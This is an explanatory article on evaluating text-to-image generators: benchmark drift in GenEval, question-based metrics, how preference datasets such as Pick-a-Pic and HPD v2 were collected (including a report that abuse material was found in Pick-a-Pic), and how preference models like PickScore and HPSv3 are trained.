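| Generator | *GenEval* score | Share correct according to people | Difference |
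|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, and it rejected correct images more often as generators got newer. The fixed rules also cause errors. If a suitcase is under a table, their bounding boxes overlap so much that the program may reject a correct image.

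The drift changed the ranking too. *GenEval* ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. Papers often reported gains of 2 or 3 points on *GenEval*, much less than its error for recent generators. *GenEval* also failed 227 of the images in *EPIC* (2026), which introduced a method for following complicated prompts, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those correct. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, but the result fits what the human annotators found.

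The benchmark had also become too easy. When a language model expanded the prompts first, people judged at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four most recent generators to be correct, so even a perfect detector would have given the generators similar scores.

### Harder prompts and a softer score

The replacement, *GenEval 2*, has 800 prompts, each with three to ten details. A detail can be an object, a number, a colour, a material, a pattern or a relation. By this count our prompt has six: two, red, cubes, left of, blue and ball. Some prompts are deliberately odd, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo".

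These prompts were much harder for the generators of 2025. Qwen-Image did best, with people judging 85.3% of the details correct, but it got every detail right in only 35.8% of its images. If each of six details had an 85% chance of being correct, independently of the others, all six would be correct about 38% of the time, so the gap is about what one would expect. Counts, positions and actions such as chasing were the hardest to get right.

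To score the images automatically, Kamath and colleagues combined *TIFA* with VQAScore. Their metric, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per detail and records the probability the VLM gives to the right answer. Suppose the cubes in our image are on the wrong side of the ball, and the VLM gives 0.9 for each of the five correct details and 0.1 for the position. The ordinary average is

(5 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 6 ≈ 0.77

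The geometric mean multiplies the six probabilities and takes the sixth root:

(0.9⁵ × 0.1)^(1/6) ≈ 0.62

The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average because a single bad detail reduces it more. The researchers use the ordinary average to estimate how many details are correct and the geometric mean to estimate whether the whole image is correct.

Given one correct and one incorrect image, each picked at random, Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore with the same VLM and 91.6% for TIFA. All three are good at this, but Soft-TIFA has an advantage here that it would not have in ordinary use. The test prompts come from templates, which can also supply a question for every detail, while prompts typed by users have no template.

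The score itself is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6 on the geometric version, but people judged only 31% of its images to be entirely correct. The worked example suggests this is because a person would mark that image as wrong, which counts as 0, while Soft-TIFA gives it 0.62. The metric is better for ranking generators than for estimating how often they succeed.

VLMs also become outdated, though perhaps more slowly than *GenEval*'s detector. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen VLM, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each version, the scores matched human judgments well for images from generators older than the VLM, but less well for images from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments declined less. The researchers suggest that a narrow question, such as whether the ball is blue, is less sensitive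 to changes in how generated images look, but they warn that Soft-TIFA could decline as much over a longer period. Developers can replace the VLM, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

### Long prompts from real users

Both versions of *GenEval* use short artificial prompts. For *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues chose 310 especially long and detailed prompts that people had typed on Arena's website between January and March 2026. These prompts average about 430 words, and CLIP's 77 tokens would cover less than a fifth of a prompt that long. Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into about 30 yes-or-no questions with dependencies between them, and a smaller Gemini model answered them.

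Of the 11 generators tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image did best, with 85.5% of the answers positive, and Ideogram 3 did worst, with 52.3%. On prompts from the older DSG benchmark, the same generators all scored between 84% and 95%, which makes them much harder to tell apart. The failures were often very specific. For example, one user asked for a portrait of a woman with two pupils in each eye, and even the best generator missed this detail.

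The ranking differed from Arena's leaderboard, which is based on people's votes. Recraft V4 was 29th on the leaderboard but fourth in this test, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 was 15th there and second to last here. Ban and colleagues infer that voters sometimes care more about looks than about small details of the prompt. That is plausible, but the prompts also differ. Arena's votes are on whatever prompts people type on the site, which are typically far shorter. A generator that handles short prompts well and 430-word prompts poorly could therefore rank higher on Arena even if no voter ignored a mistake.

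### Bad questions and wrong answers

A question-based score is only as good as its questions. If the language model generates a question about whether the cubes are next to the ball, instead of to the left of it, an image with the cubes on the wrong side gets full marks. If no question covers the number of cubes, an image with five scores as well as one with two. Kamath and colleagues note that language models are more likely to leave something out when a prompt has many details. Occasionally, question generation fails altogether. When Ban and colleagues prepared 10,000 ordinary Arena prompts for training generators, 154 produced no usable questions.

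As a test of how much the choice of question writer matters, GPT-5.4 wrote a second set of questions for *Arena-T2I Hard*. All the scores fell by between 5 and 9 percentage points, but no generator moved more than one place in the ranking. A generator's score therefore depends partly on who wrote the questions, but its place in the ranking is fairly stable.

The VLM's answers can be wrong too. Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 generated images, then compared the answers with those of several VLMs. The most accurate VLM, which they used for the ranking, agreed with the person 93% of the time. At 30 questions per image, this implies about two wrong answers each. Many of these errors should cancel out when averaged over 310 prompts, but a consistent error, such as miscounting small objects, would not. The test images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a 2024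 generator. VQAScore declined on newer images, so the VLM may also be less accurate on images from the generators it was ranking.

Some of CLIP's problems persist in metrics built on newer models. *DynEval* (2026) shows cases where *TIFA* scored an image's content inaccurately and where EvalMuse, a metric trained on 40,000 human ratings, failed on negation and counting. *DynEval* proposes a competing metric, and its examples were chosen to illustrate weaknesses in the others, so they don't show how common the errors are. Kasaei and colleagues found that question-based scores often bunch up near the maximum, which makes it hard to choose between two good images.

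### What nobody asked about

Even with perfect questions and answers, a question-based metric would miss preferences that the prompt doesn't state. For example, a glossy photograph of toys on a carpet and a flat diagram for a geometry lesson could both show red cubes to the left of a blue ball. Both would score 6 out of 6 because the prompt doesn't mention a style. If the user had written "a flat diagram of", a good list of questions would include one about it, but the score doesn't help a user who wanted a diagram and assumed that was understood.

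Additions go unnoticed for the same reason. If the generator puts a cat behind the ball, the score stays the same because none of the six questions mentions a cat. No list of questions could cover everything that might be added, so researchers have written separate questions for additions they expect. Ban and colleagues' training method, which penalises unrequested additions, uses a second list of questions for each prompt. These questions cover explicit instructions, such as "no people", and restrictions that a language model infers from the prompt. There are about 26,000 of them for 10,000 prompts, compared with 182,000 questions about what the images should contain.

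*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) instead used a VLM to answer the same four yes-or-no questions about every image, regardless of the prompt, to detect visual styles that a generator had learned to use by default. This works for styles that the researchers already know about. It can't determine whether a particular user would have minded the cat, because neither the prompt nor the image contains that information. To find out, someone has to show people the images and record which ones they choose.

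## How were Pick-a-Pic and the other preference datasets collected?

A preference dataset consists of prompts, images and a record of which images people chose. The best-known one for image generators is Pick-a-Pic, which Kirstain and colleagues released in 2023. Companies usually kept such records to themselves, and the team wanted a dataset that any researcher could use. Several other teams published datasets between 2023 and 2025. Some recorded the choices of people who were making images for themselves, and others paid raters to judge images for prompts other people had written. The instructions differed too, so people might have preferred an image in one dataset but rejected it in another.

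### The Pick-a-Pic website

The choices in Pick-a-Pic come from a website for generating images. A user typed a prompt, got two images, and either clicked one or declared a tie. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the on-screen instruction: "Click the image you personally prefer." The site then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user kept choosing until they changed the prompt. If the shop owner typed "a bicycle leaning on a red door" and preferred the first image to the second, she would next choose between the first image and a third. Each choice became a dataset entry containing the prompt, the two images and the result.

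The team also tried showing four images at once, and showing two without the option of a tie. Showing two images and allowing ties kept users more engaged and produced more agreement between raters.

Every image came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (an adaptation of Stable Diffusion 1.5) or an early variant of Stable Diffusion XL, with varying guidance scales. These generators made many more visible mistakes than those of 2026, so users were probably often choosing between a flawed image and a less flawed one.

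Kirstain and colleagues found users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and agree to have their prompts and choices published under an anonymous ID. The team banned people who generated sexual content, ran several copies of the site at once, or made their choices implausibly fast.

Kirstain and colleagues argue that users who want an image are better judges of it than paid raters. These users have a reason to write inventive prompts and, unlike paid raters, they know what the image is for. When the researchers' friends and colleagues judged the same pairs of images, they often disagreed with the users.

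The argument is strongest for users who wanted an image for a purpose. Someone who followed a Reddit link to try out an image generator may not have had one, and Kirstain and colleagues accept that some users may have chosen carelessly. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses the data for training, describes the data's origin as both its main strength and its main caveat.

### Several sizes and one test set

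Papers give different sizes for Pick-a-Pic, partly because the website kept running while the researchers worked. Their experiments used an earlier version of the data, after some filtering for sexual content:

| | Choices | Prompts | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything collected when the paper appeared | 968,965 | 66,798 | 6,394 |
| Training set in the paper's experiments | 583,747 | 37,523 | 4,375 |

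The team later released a larger version, Pick-a-Pic v2. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) reports 959,040 pairs in its training set, while *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293, probably because the lower count leaves out ties.

To test preference models, Kirstain and colleagues selected 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and kept one choice per prompt. Half of these choices went into a validation set, which helps researchers decide when to stop training, and half into the test set. The training set contains no choices for these prompts. Otherwise, a model could train on one of the shop owner's choices and then be tested on almost the same choice, with one of the two images unchanged.

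Each test prompt comes from a different user, which also keeps a few very active users from dominating the test. But the team split the data by prompt, not by user, so the training set can include a test user's choices on other prompts. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts choices on new prompts, which may be easier than predicting the choices of new people.

### Choices from chat logs

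*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) built the Human Preference Dataset v1 (HPD v1) from choices that users of a Stable Diffusion Discord server had already made. Users sent prompts to a bot, which usually returned four images, and they could send one back to get refined versions. The researchers downloaded the chat history and counted the image sent back as the preferred one. This gave them 25,205 choices among 98,807 images, made by 2,659 users.

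These users were not doing a rating task, so no instructions could influence their choices. However, they may not always have sent back the image that looked best. A user might pick an image with a promising layout and a badly drawn face because the bot could fix the face.

*ImageGem* (2025) introduced a much larger dataset of this kind. It contains logs of 57,000 people using 242,000 user-customised generators between September 2023 and January 2025. Unlike HPD v1, it was designed for studying what individual users like.

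### Paid raters and their rules

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired raters through an annotation company to build ImageRewardDB. The images and prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. An algorithm selected 10,000 varied prompts, each with four to nine images. Applicants studied the rules and took a test, and the team rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other raters. After two months the team had usable rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs.

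A rater first categorised the prompt and noted whether the user's intent was unclear. The rater then scored each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. Fidelity means that things look as they should. For example, a unicorn has one horn and a person eats noodles with utensils. The rater also ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies, which affected about 21% of the images. Finally, the rater sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores.

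When the criteria conflicted, fidelity and harmlessness usually counted for more than matching the prompt. An image that matched the prompt better could win only if the match was clearly better and the image was just slightly worse in other ways. Harmful images included violent, pornographic and demeaning ones, as well as any that distressed the rater.

The raters judged images made from other people's prompts. Xu and colleagues gave them Chinese machine translations of the prompts and told them to look up unfamiliar words, such as the names of Western artists. If part of a prompt remained unclear, raters could judge the image as a whole.

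Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) also paid 57 raters for HPD v2. It is much larger than HPD v1, with 798,090 choices, and includes photographs and images from several kinds of generator. Raters ranked groups of images for the same prompt. Many of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, but a language model had edited them to improve their quality and remove bias, as Abdel Magid and colleagues explain. The instructions mentioned personal taste, image quality and the match to the prompt. Raters were to rank a better-looking image above one that matched the prompt better.

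Published sources differ on whether HPD v2's size counts images or pairs of images. Wu and colleagues' abstract gives 433,760 pairs, but *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with the earlier paper, gives about 434,000 images. The second reading seems more likely, since ranking four images produces six pairs.

Two datasets collect separate judgments on different qualities of an image. In MHP (Multi-dimensional Human Preference), which was used to train the preference model MPS, raters choose between images separately on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality, so they can record that one image is prettier and the other more faithful to the prompt. RichHF-18K contains images from Pick-a-Pic with scores for several qualities and heatmaps that show where the problems are. A heatmap could show that an image of a bicycle lost points for its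 broken spokes, which a choice between two images can't show.

Ma and colleagues built HPDv3, the newest of the large datasets, by extending HPD v2 with images from newer generators and 57,759 photographs. They also added 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users choose one of four images on Discord, much as in HPD v1. Paid raters judged the other new pairs. Their instructions, printed in the supplement to *HPSv3*, were to choose the image they preferred based on fineness of detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, and not only on how well it fit the text.

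| Dataset | Size | Who chose | Images | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 583,747 training pairs | 4,375 website users, for their own prompts | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Click the image "you personally prefer" |
| HPD v1 (2023) | 25,205 choices, 98,807 images | 2,659 Discord users, for their own prompts | Stable Diffusion | None |
| ImageRewardDB (2023) | 136,892 pairs | Trained, paid raters | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB | Match, fidelity and harmlessness, with match usually counting least |
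| HPD v2 (2023) | 798,090 choices | 57 paid raters | Several kinds of generator, photographs | Taste, quality and match, with looks before match |
| MHP (2024) | About 918,000 pairs, 608,000 images | Annotators | Several kinds of generator | Separate choices for separate qualities |
| RichHF-18K (2024) | About 18,000 images | Annotators | Images from Pick-a-Pic | Score each image and mark its faults |
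| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17 million pairs, 1.08 million images | Paid raters who passed a test, and Midjourney users | 16 generators including Midjourney, photographs | Choose by detail, artistry and other qualities, not only by match |

### What a recorded preference means

Suppose a prompt asks for a bicycle on a red door. One image shows a smeared bicycle with broken spokes on a red door, and another shows a perfect bicycle on a white door. Under ImageRewardDB's rules, the second image should probably win because broken spokes are a fidelity problem. If the bicycle were only slightly blurred, the first image could win because its door is red. Under HPD v2's rules, the better-looking image wins even though its door is the wrong colour. A preference model trained on such labels may learn to give high scores to images with the wrong colour because the raters were instructed to overlook such errors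 in better-looking images.

Suppose the choice is between a bare outline of the bicycle and a detailed, sunlit street. HPDv3's raters would probably choose the street, since their instructions mention detail and artistry. On the Pick-a-Pic website, the shop owner would choose the outline for her stencil. Her choice is better evidence of what she wanted than a rater's would be. But the dataset doesn't include her reason, and most other people who typed the same prompt might choose the street.

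A label from a paid rater is easier to interpret because we know the rules the rater was given. It is useful for learning, for example, whether a generator draws bicycles properly. A label from the user reflects what they wanted, but also their taste, mood and whatever else affected the click. Neither kind of label is a neutral measure of quality. Even small changes in wording can matter, as Mannering and colleagues found when they had people rank pictures of faces.

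### What the agreement filter removes

Ma and colleagues took more care than earlier teams to make their raters consistent. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. Each applicant then judged 20 of these pairs and had to give the accepted answer on at least 16. This test probably removed careless applicants, but it could also have removed careful ones whose taste differed from the artists'.

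Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence above 95% went into the training data for HPSv3, the team's preference model. The confidence can differ from the share of raters who agreed. In one example in the supplement, eight of nine raters (89%) gave the same answer and the confidence was 98%.

As a simplified example of such a filter, suppose nine people judge each pair independently, and we keep the pair only if at least eight of them agree. If 95% of people would prefer the same image, the pair has about a 93% chance of being kept. If people are divided 60 to 40, the chance is only about 7%. The filter would discard some pairs that were confusing or badly judged, but also some on which people's tastes really differ, so the remaining data would make people look more alike than they are.

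Agreement between raters averaged 76.5% in HPDv3, compared with 59.9% in HPD v2. Ma and colleagues present this as a sign of better annotation. Better raters may well have helped, but the pairs could also have been easier to judge. HPDv3 includes attractive photographs, chosen with the help of an aesthetic score, and images from generators as old as GLIDE (2021), and raters can easily agree on which of those looks better.

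In two examples from the supplement, raters took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the fastest answers took about one second. That is enough time to see which image is more striking, but hardly enough to check every detail of a long prompt.

About 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40, and the largest group, nearly 39%, was between 21 and 30. About 56% were women. The supplement describes the age range as an advantage because young raters know current fashions. That may help with designing clothes for people in their twenties, but the same scores also rank images meant for older people. Pick-a-Pic identifies its users only by anonymous IDs, so a similar skew there would be harder to detect.

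### Busy users and recurring images

The number of choices in a dataset can make it seem more varied than it is. In Pick-a-Pic's training set, the average user made about 133 choices, but some made far more. The site originally limited each person to 1,000 interactions, and the team raised the limit from time to time. A hundred users who reached the original limit could have supplied about 17% of the training set. Kirstain and colleagues don't report how much the busiest users contributed. By comparison, no user made more than 267 choices in HPD v1, or about 1% of the total.

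One benefit of heavy use is that it reveals individual tastes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) selected the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most pairs, set aside 50 pairs from each for testing, and used the rest to learn that person's preferences. This would be impossible with only a few choices per person. For a model meant to represent people in general, though, a thousand choices by one person are much less informative than one choice each by a thousand people.

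Prompts also recur in Pick-a-Pic, which often has more than 100 images for a single prompt, according to the supplement to *HPSv3*. The website's design is probably part of the reason, because users who kept choosing between images without changing the prompt kept adding new images for it.

The same design makes images recur. If the shop owner's first image beats ten others in a row, the dataset gets ten pairs but only 11 images, and that first image wins every pair. If it shows evening sun, a preference model gets ten examples of evening sun winning, all from one person's opinion of one picture. The 959,040 pairs in v2 would contain about 1.9 million images if none appeared twice, but there are only about 1.03 million combinations of prompt and image.

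The replacement design also gave users a reason to click that had nothing to do with preference. They saw a new image only after judging the current pair or changing the prompt, so somebody who disliked both images might have clicked one just to see a new one. A tie would have been more accurate, but it doesn't distinguish two good images from two bad ones.

### Sexual content and child abuse material

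Kirstain and colleagues tried to keep sexual content out of Pick-a-Pic by banning users and blocking prompts that contained listed words, but they acknowledged that some remained. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) showed how serious the problem was. The researchers drew ten random samples of 1,000 entries from the training set and kept the image the user preferred in each entry, or a random one if there was a tie. A vision model labelled what each image showed, and the researchers looked for labels that occurred together unexpectedly. They then checked the images and prompts concerned.

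The study found pornography, sexualised images of women and children, and child sexual abuse material, but didn't estimate how common this material was in the whole dataset. Some prompts had asked for it, despite the filter. Others were harmless, but the generator added nudity, as when "Japanese redhead woman" produced a naked figure. Checking prompts for forbidden words can't catch such images, because the prompts themselves are harmless.

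This is worse in a preference dataset because the material was among the preferred images, so a model trained on these choices learns to give similar images higher scores. ImageRewardDB's rules instead required raters to rank harmful images lower. For HPD v1, Wu and colleagues ran an automatic detector on the images themselves. This can catch nudity that a prompt doesn't mention, though such detectors also make mistakes.

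Abdel Magid and colleagues sent the IDs of the entries they had flagged to Pick-a-Pic's creators, who responded promptly and took the dataset offline. *FestDPO* still trained on v2 in September 2026, and *Personalize at Test Time* used v1 a month later. Researchers may be using copies made before the withdrawal or a later release. Neither paper mentions the abuse material in its description of the data.

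Newer collections also include choices from Pick-a-Pic, such as the training data for HPSv3, which contains 350,000 randomly selected pairs. Withdrawing Pick-a-Pic also doesn't change the models already trained on it, such as PickScore, which is still widely used. In 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising images for a higher PickScore made sexualised results more common.

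## How is a preference model trained from people's choices?

A preference model learns from past choices to score images that nobody has compared. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic choices, starting from a CLIP model that could already measure how well an image fits a prompt. Training adjusted this model so that the images people had chosen tended to score higher than the ones they had rejected. The team adapted the method from InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI had trained on people's rankings of its answers.

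### From two vectors to a loss

PickScore has the same two encoders as CLIP. The score is the inner product of their vectors (the cosine before dividing by the lengths) times a number T:

score = (text vector · image vector) × T

CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, so their inner product equals their cosine. The model learns T, called the temperature, along with its other parameters. T is needed because two images for the same prompt usually have similar cosines. If image A has a cosine of 0.22 and image B has 0.21, using the cosines as scores would give A barely more than a 50% chance of being chosen. With a temperature of 100, the scores are 22 and 21.

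A formula called the softmax turns the scores into predicted chances:

chance of A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

For scores of 22 and 21, this gives probabilities of 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. The formula is equivalent to Bradley–Terry, so the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores.

Training compares these predictions with what the user did. The record is [1, 0] if the user chose A, [0, 1] if they chose B, and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the record p and the prediction q:

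loss = p_A × (log p_A − log q_A) + p_B × (log p_B − log q_B)

A term with p = 0 counts as zero. For scores of 22 and 21, the possible results are:

| User's choice | Loss | Effect of training on A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | −log 0.73 = 0.31 | Increases it |
| B | −log 0.27 = 1.31 | Reduces it |
| Tie | 0.12 | Reduces it |

The size of the adjustment depends on how far the prediction was from the user's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73 and the user chose A, the gap is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the user chose B, the gap is 0.73. Surprising choices therefore change the model most, whether they reveal something new about people's taste or come from a careless click.

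### Weights, cost and a failed variant

Some prompts have far more choices than others. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that prompts occurring more than 50 times in Pick-a-Pic made up only 4.7% of the different prompts but 34.9% of the choices. To stop these prompts from dominating, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each choice in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurred. If the shop owner made ten choices for "a bicycle leaning on a red door", each counts a tenth as much as a choice for a prompt that occurred only once. The weighting also limits the damage when one image wins all ten. But it doesn't account for who made each choice, so a user who typed hundreds of different prompts still has a large influence.

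Training took less than an hour on eight A100 processors. It ran for 4,000 steps of 128 choices each, or 512,000 choices in all, slightly less than one pass through the training set. The team measured accuracy on the validation set every 100 steps and kept the most accurate version. They did not search for better settings.

Pick-a-Pic also tested a loss closer to CLIP's original one, in which the chosen image had to score higher than every other image in the batch as well as the rejected one. The researchers expected this to preserve CLIP's general abilities without reducing accuracy much, but accuracy on the test set was 65.2%, compared with 70.5% for the ordinary loss. The extra images were mostly for other prompts, so learning to tell a bicycle from a bowl of soup may have used capacity that the model needed for the harder task of predicting which of two bicycles people prefer.

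### What the loss does not require

Without those extra images, the loss never requires an image of a bicycle to score higher than an image of a bowl of soup when the prompt asks for a bicycle. PickScore probably still scores the bicycle higher, but only because it was fine-tuned from CLIP.

Scores for different prompts need not be comparable either. If we add 8 to both scores in the example, they become 30 and 29, but the predicted chances stay at 0.73 and 0.27 and the loss doesn't change. The model could add a different amount for every prompt without changing the loss, so an image of soup that scores 30 is not necessarily better than an image of a bicycle that scores 22. This does little harm when researchers compare generators on the same prompts, since every generator's score for a given prompt includes the same added amount. It matters more if a developer filters a collection by keeping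 every image that scores above 25, because the filter may favour certain prompts instead of good images.

The loss also doesn't separate faithfulness to the prompt from beauty, because the data don't record which of the two decided a user's choice. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favoured more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes even when those images matched the prompt less well.

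### The same method with other choices

Two models in the HPS series closely resemble PickScore. The first HPS, described in *Human Preference Score* (2023), is a smaller CLIP model trained on 20,205 of the Discord choices in HPD v1. Its developers shrank each whole image and padded the short side instead of cropping at random, which is a common way to add variety to training data. They found that this helped. A crop can remove what made someone choose or reject an image.

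HPSv2 and PickScore use the same loss, the same size of CLIP model, and the same number of training steps and choices per step. They differ mainly in their data, since HPSv2 was trained on the choices of paid raters who had to prioritize an image's appearance over its match to the prompt. If the two models rate an image differently, the cause is therefore more likely to be their training data than their design.

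Wu and colleagues trained only the later layers of the two encoders. They also measured what happened when they left one encoder entirely unchanged:

| What they trained | Accuracy on HPD v2 |
|---|---|
| Later layers of both encoders | 83.3% |
| Image encoder only | 82.9% |
| Text encoder only | 78.4% |

Almost all of the benefit came from changing how the model encodes images. This suggests that the model learned a lot from the raters' choices about how a good picture looks and little about how to interpret a prompt, which would fit the raters' instructions. The team chose the model's settings by their accuracy on this same test set, so the 83.3% is probably slightly too high.

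### Combining the image with the prompt

PickScore and HPSv2, like CLIP, encode the image without access to the prompt. ImageReward is based on BLIP, a model that can combine image and prompt earlier. As it processes the prompt, cross-attention lets each word draw on information from different parts of the image. A small network, the scoring head, then turns the result into a single number. Unlike a cosine, this number has no fixed range. On real users' prompts, the average score ranged from −1.24 for the weakest of six generators to 0.26 for the strongest.

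Xu and colleagues split each rater's ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine images gives up to 36 pairs. They left out ties and, for the remaining pairs, used the same loss that PickScore uses when there is a clear winner.

ImageReward quickly began to memorise its training pairs, and keeping 70% of BLIP's layers fixed worked best against this. With the full training set of about 8,000 prompts, ImageReward reached an accuracy of 65.1%, while a version based on CLIP reached 63.0%. The BLIP version needed only 1,000 prompts to do about as well as the CLIP version did with the full set. Cross-attention is one possible reason for BLIP's advantage, but Xu and colleagues point out that BLIP's original training data had also been prepared differently.

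HPSv3, from 2025, goes further and replaces CLIP with a full vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, followed by a scoring head. Ma and colleagues argued that the features CLIP and BLIP extract are too limited for judging images. They trained three models on the same data to compare them:

| Starting model | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
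| Qwen2-VL-2B | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The large VLM was clearly the best, but the small one did worse than CLIP on three of the four tests. So using a VLM isn't enough by itself, and the size of the model seems to matter a great deal. Training also took more computation. Ma and colleagues trained every part of HPSv3 on 1.5 million pairs, going through them twice on 48 processors.

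### Scores with separate parts

A single score can't show whether an image lost because it was ugly or because it didn't match the prompt. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MPS, a preference model that judges one named quality at a time. MPS receives the image, the prompt and a list of words that represents the quality. For aesthetics, the list is light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance and artistry. For the match to the prompt, it includes quantity, attributes and position.

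MPS estimates how closely each word of the prompt is related to the list and hides the words below a threshold. Cross-attention then combines the image with the remaining words. For "a bicycle leaning on a red door", MPS might keep "red" when scoring aesthetics and "leaning on" when scoring the match. The loss is PickScore's, summed over the four qualities that raters judged separately.

| Version, all trained on the same data | Overall | Aesthetics | Match | Detail |
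|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore's design | 70.7% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 57.5% |
| With cross-attention | 74.1% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| With cross-attention and word lists (MPS) | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| A separate MPS for each quality | 73.5% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.8% |

The word lists greatly improved the predictions for single qualities, probably in large part because a model without them has to use one score for four different judgments. The comparison with separate models is more informative, and it suggests that learning the qualities together helps, especially for detail. The lists hardly changed how accurately MPS predicted which image people preferred overall.

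*VisionReward* (2024) also makes the parts of a score visible, by building it from answers to yes-or-no questions. Its developers trained a VLM, CogVLM2, on millions of these questions about images, together with the answers. To score an image, the VLM answers a fixed series of questions, and each answer has a weight. The developers found the weights by logistic regression, choosing those that best predict which of two images people prefer from the differences between the answers for each image.

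Suppose there are three questions, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0:

| Question | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the image sharp? | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Are the objects well formed? | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| Is the lighting attractive? | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 1.7 | 1.3 |

A leads by 0.4, which gives it about a 60% chance of being chosen. The table also shows that A leads because well-formed objects outweighed attractive lighting. Adding up only the questions about one quality gives a score for that quality.

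The questions resemble those in *TIFA*, but *TIFA* writes new ones for each prompt and gives them equal weight. *VisionReward*'s weights reflect what people in its data cared about on average. The shop owner needs a bare outline with no lighting for her stencil, and it would lose the same 0.8 as a badly lit photograph.

### Allowing for doubtful labels

People can disagree about which of two images is better, and they can click the wrong one by mistake. PickScore's loss treats every clear choice as equally reliable, so a wrong click that contradicts a confident prediction has a large effect on training. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had the model predict a mean score and a measure of uncertainty for each image, which together describe a bell curve of possible scores. The model then predicts the chance that image A wins by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' bell curves.

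Suppose image A has a mean score of 2 and image B has a mean score of 1. With no uncertainty, A has a 73% chance of winning. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the chance falls to about 68%. This raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.39 when A wins, but lowers it from 1.31 to about 1.13 when B wins. Training can therefore limit the loss on confusing pairs by increasing the standard deviations of their scores, instead of distorting the mean scores to fit every label.

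The benefit was modest, and changing the starting model made a much bigger difference. Compared with an ordinary ranking loss on the same Qwen model, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3 and by 0.1 points on HPD v2. The largest gain was on Pick-a-Pic, from 70.6% to 72.8%, but that is only about 11 of the test set's 500 pairs.

### Keeping up with newer generators

*HPSv3++* (2026) addresses two weaknesses of HPSv3. HPSv3 was trained on few images from the strongest recent generators, so its scores for their images are less reliable. Also, when developers train a generator on HPSv3's scores, the images for each prompt become more alike and their scores move closer together, which makes the better images harder to identify.

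The researchers collected new choices between pairs of images from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image. In older datasets the two images often come from different generators, and a model can do well by recognising which generator is stronger. Raters judged the match to the prompt and the aesthetics separately. The team then discarded a label if HPSv3 and a general VLM both disagreed with it. This cut the labels on prompt matching by about a third, from 145,000 to 95,000, and those on aesthetics by more than a quarter. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but others may have reflected something that people noticed and both models missed, and those would be the most useful for training a new preference model. The team filtered the test pairs in the same way, so the test is probably easier than predicting unfiltered choices.

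Training on new pairs can make a model worse on old ones. To avoid this, the researchers computed two adjustments at each step, one to improve the model on the new data and one to improve it on the old data, HPDv3. If the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the new adjustment. For example, suppose the new adjustment would change two of the model's numbers by (1, −1) and the old one would change them by (0, 1). The two adjustments move the second number in opposite directions, so the program drops the −1 and applies (1, 0).

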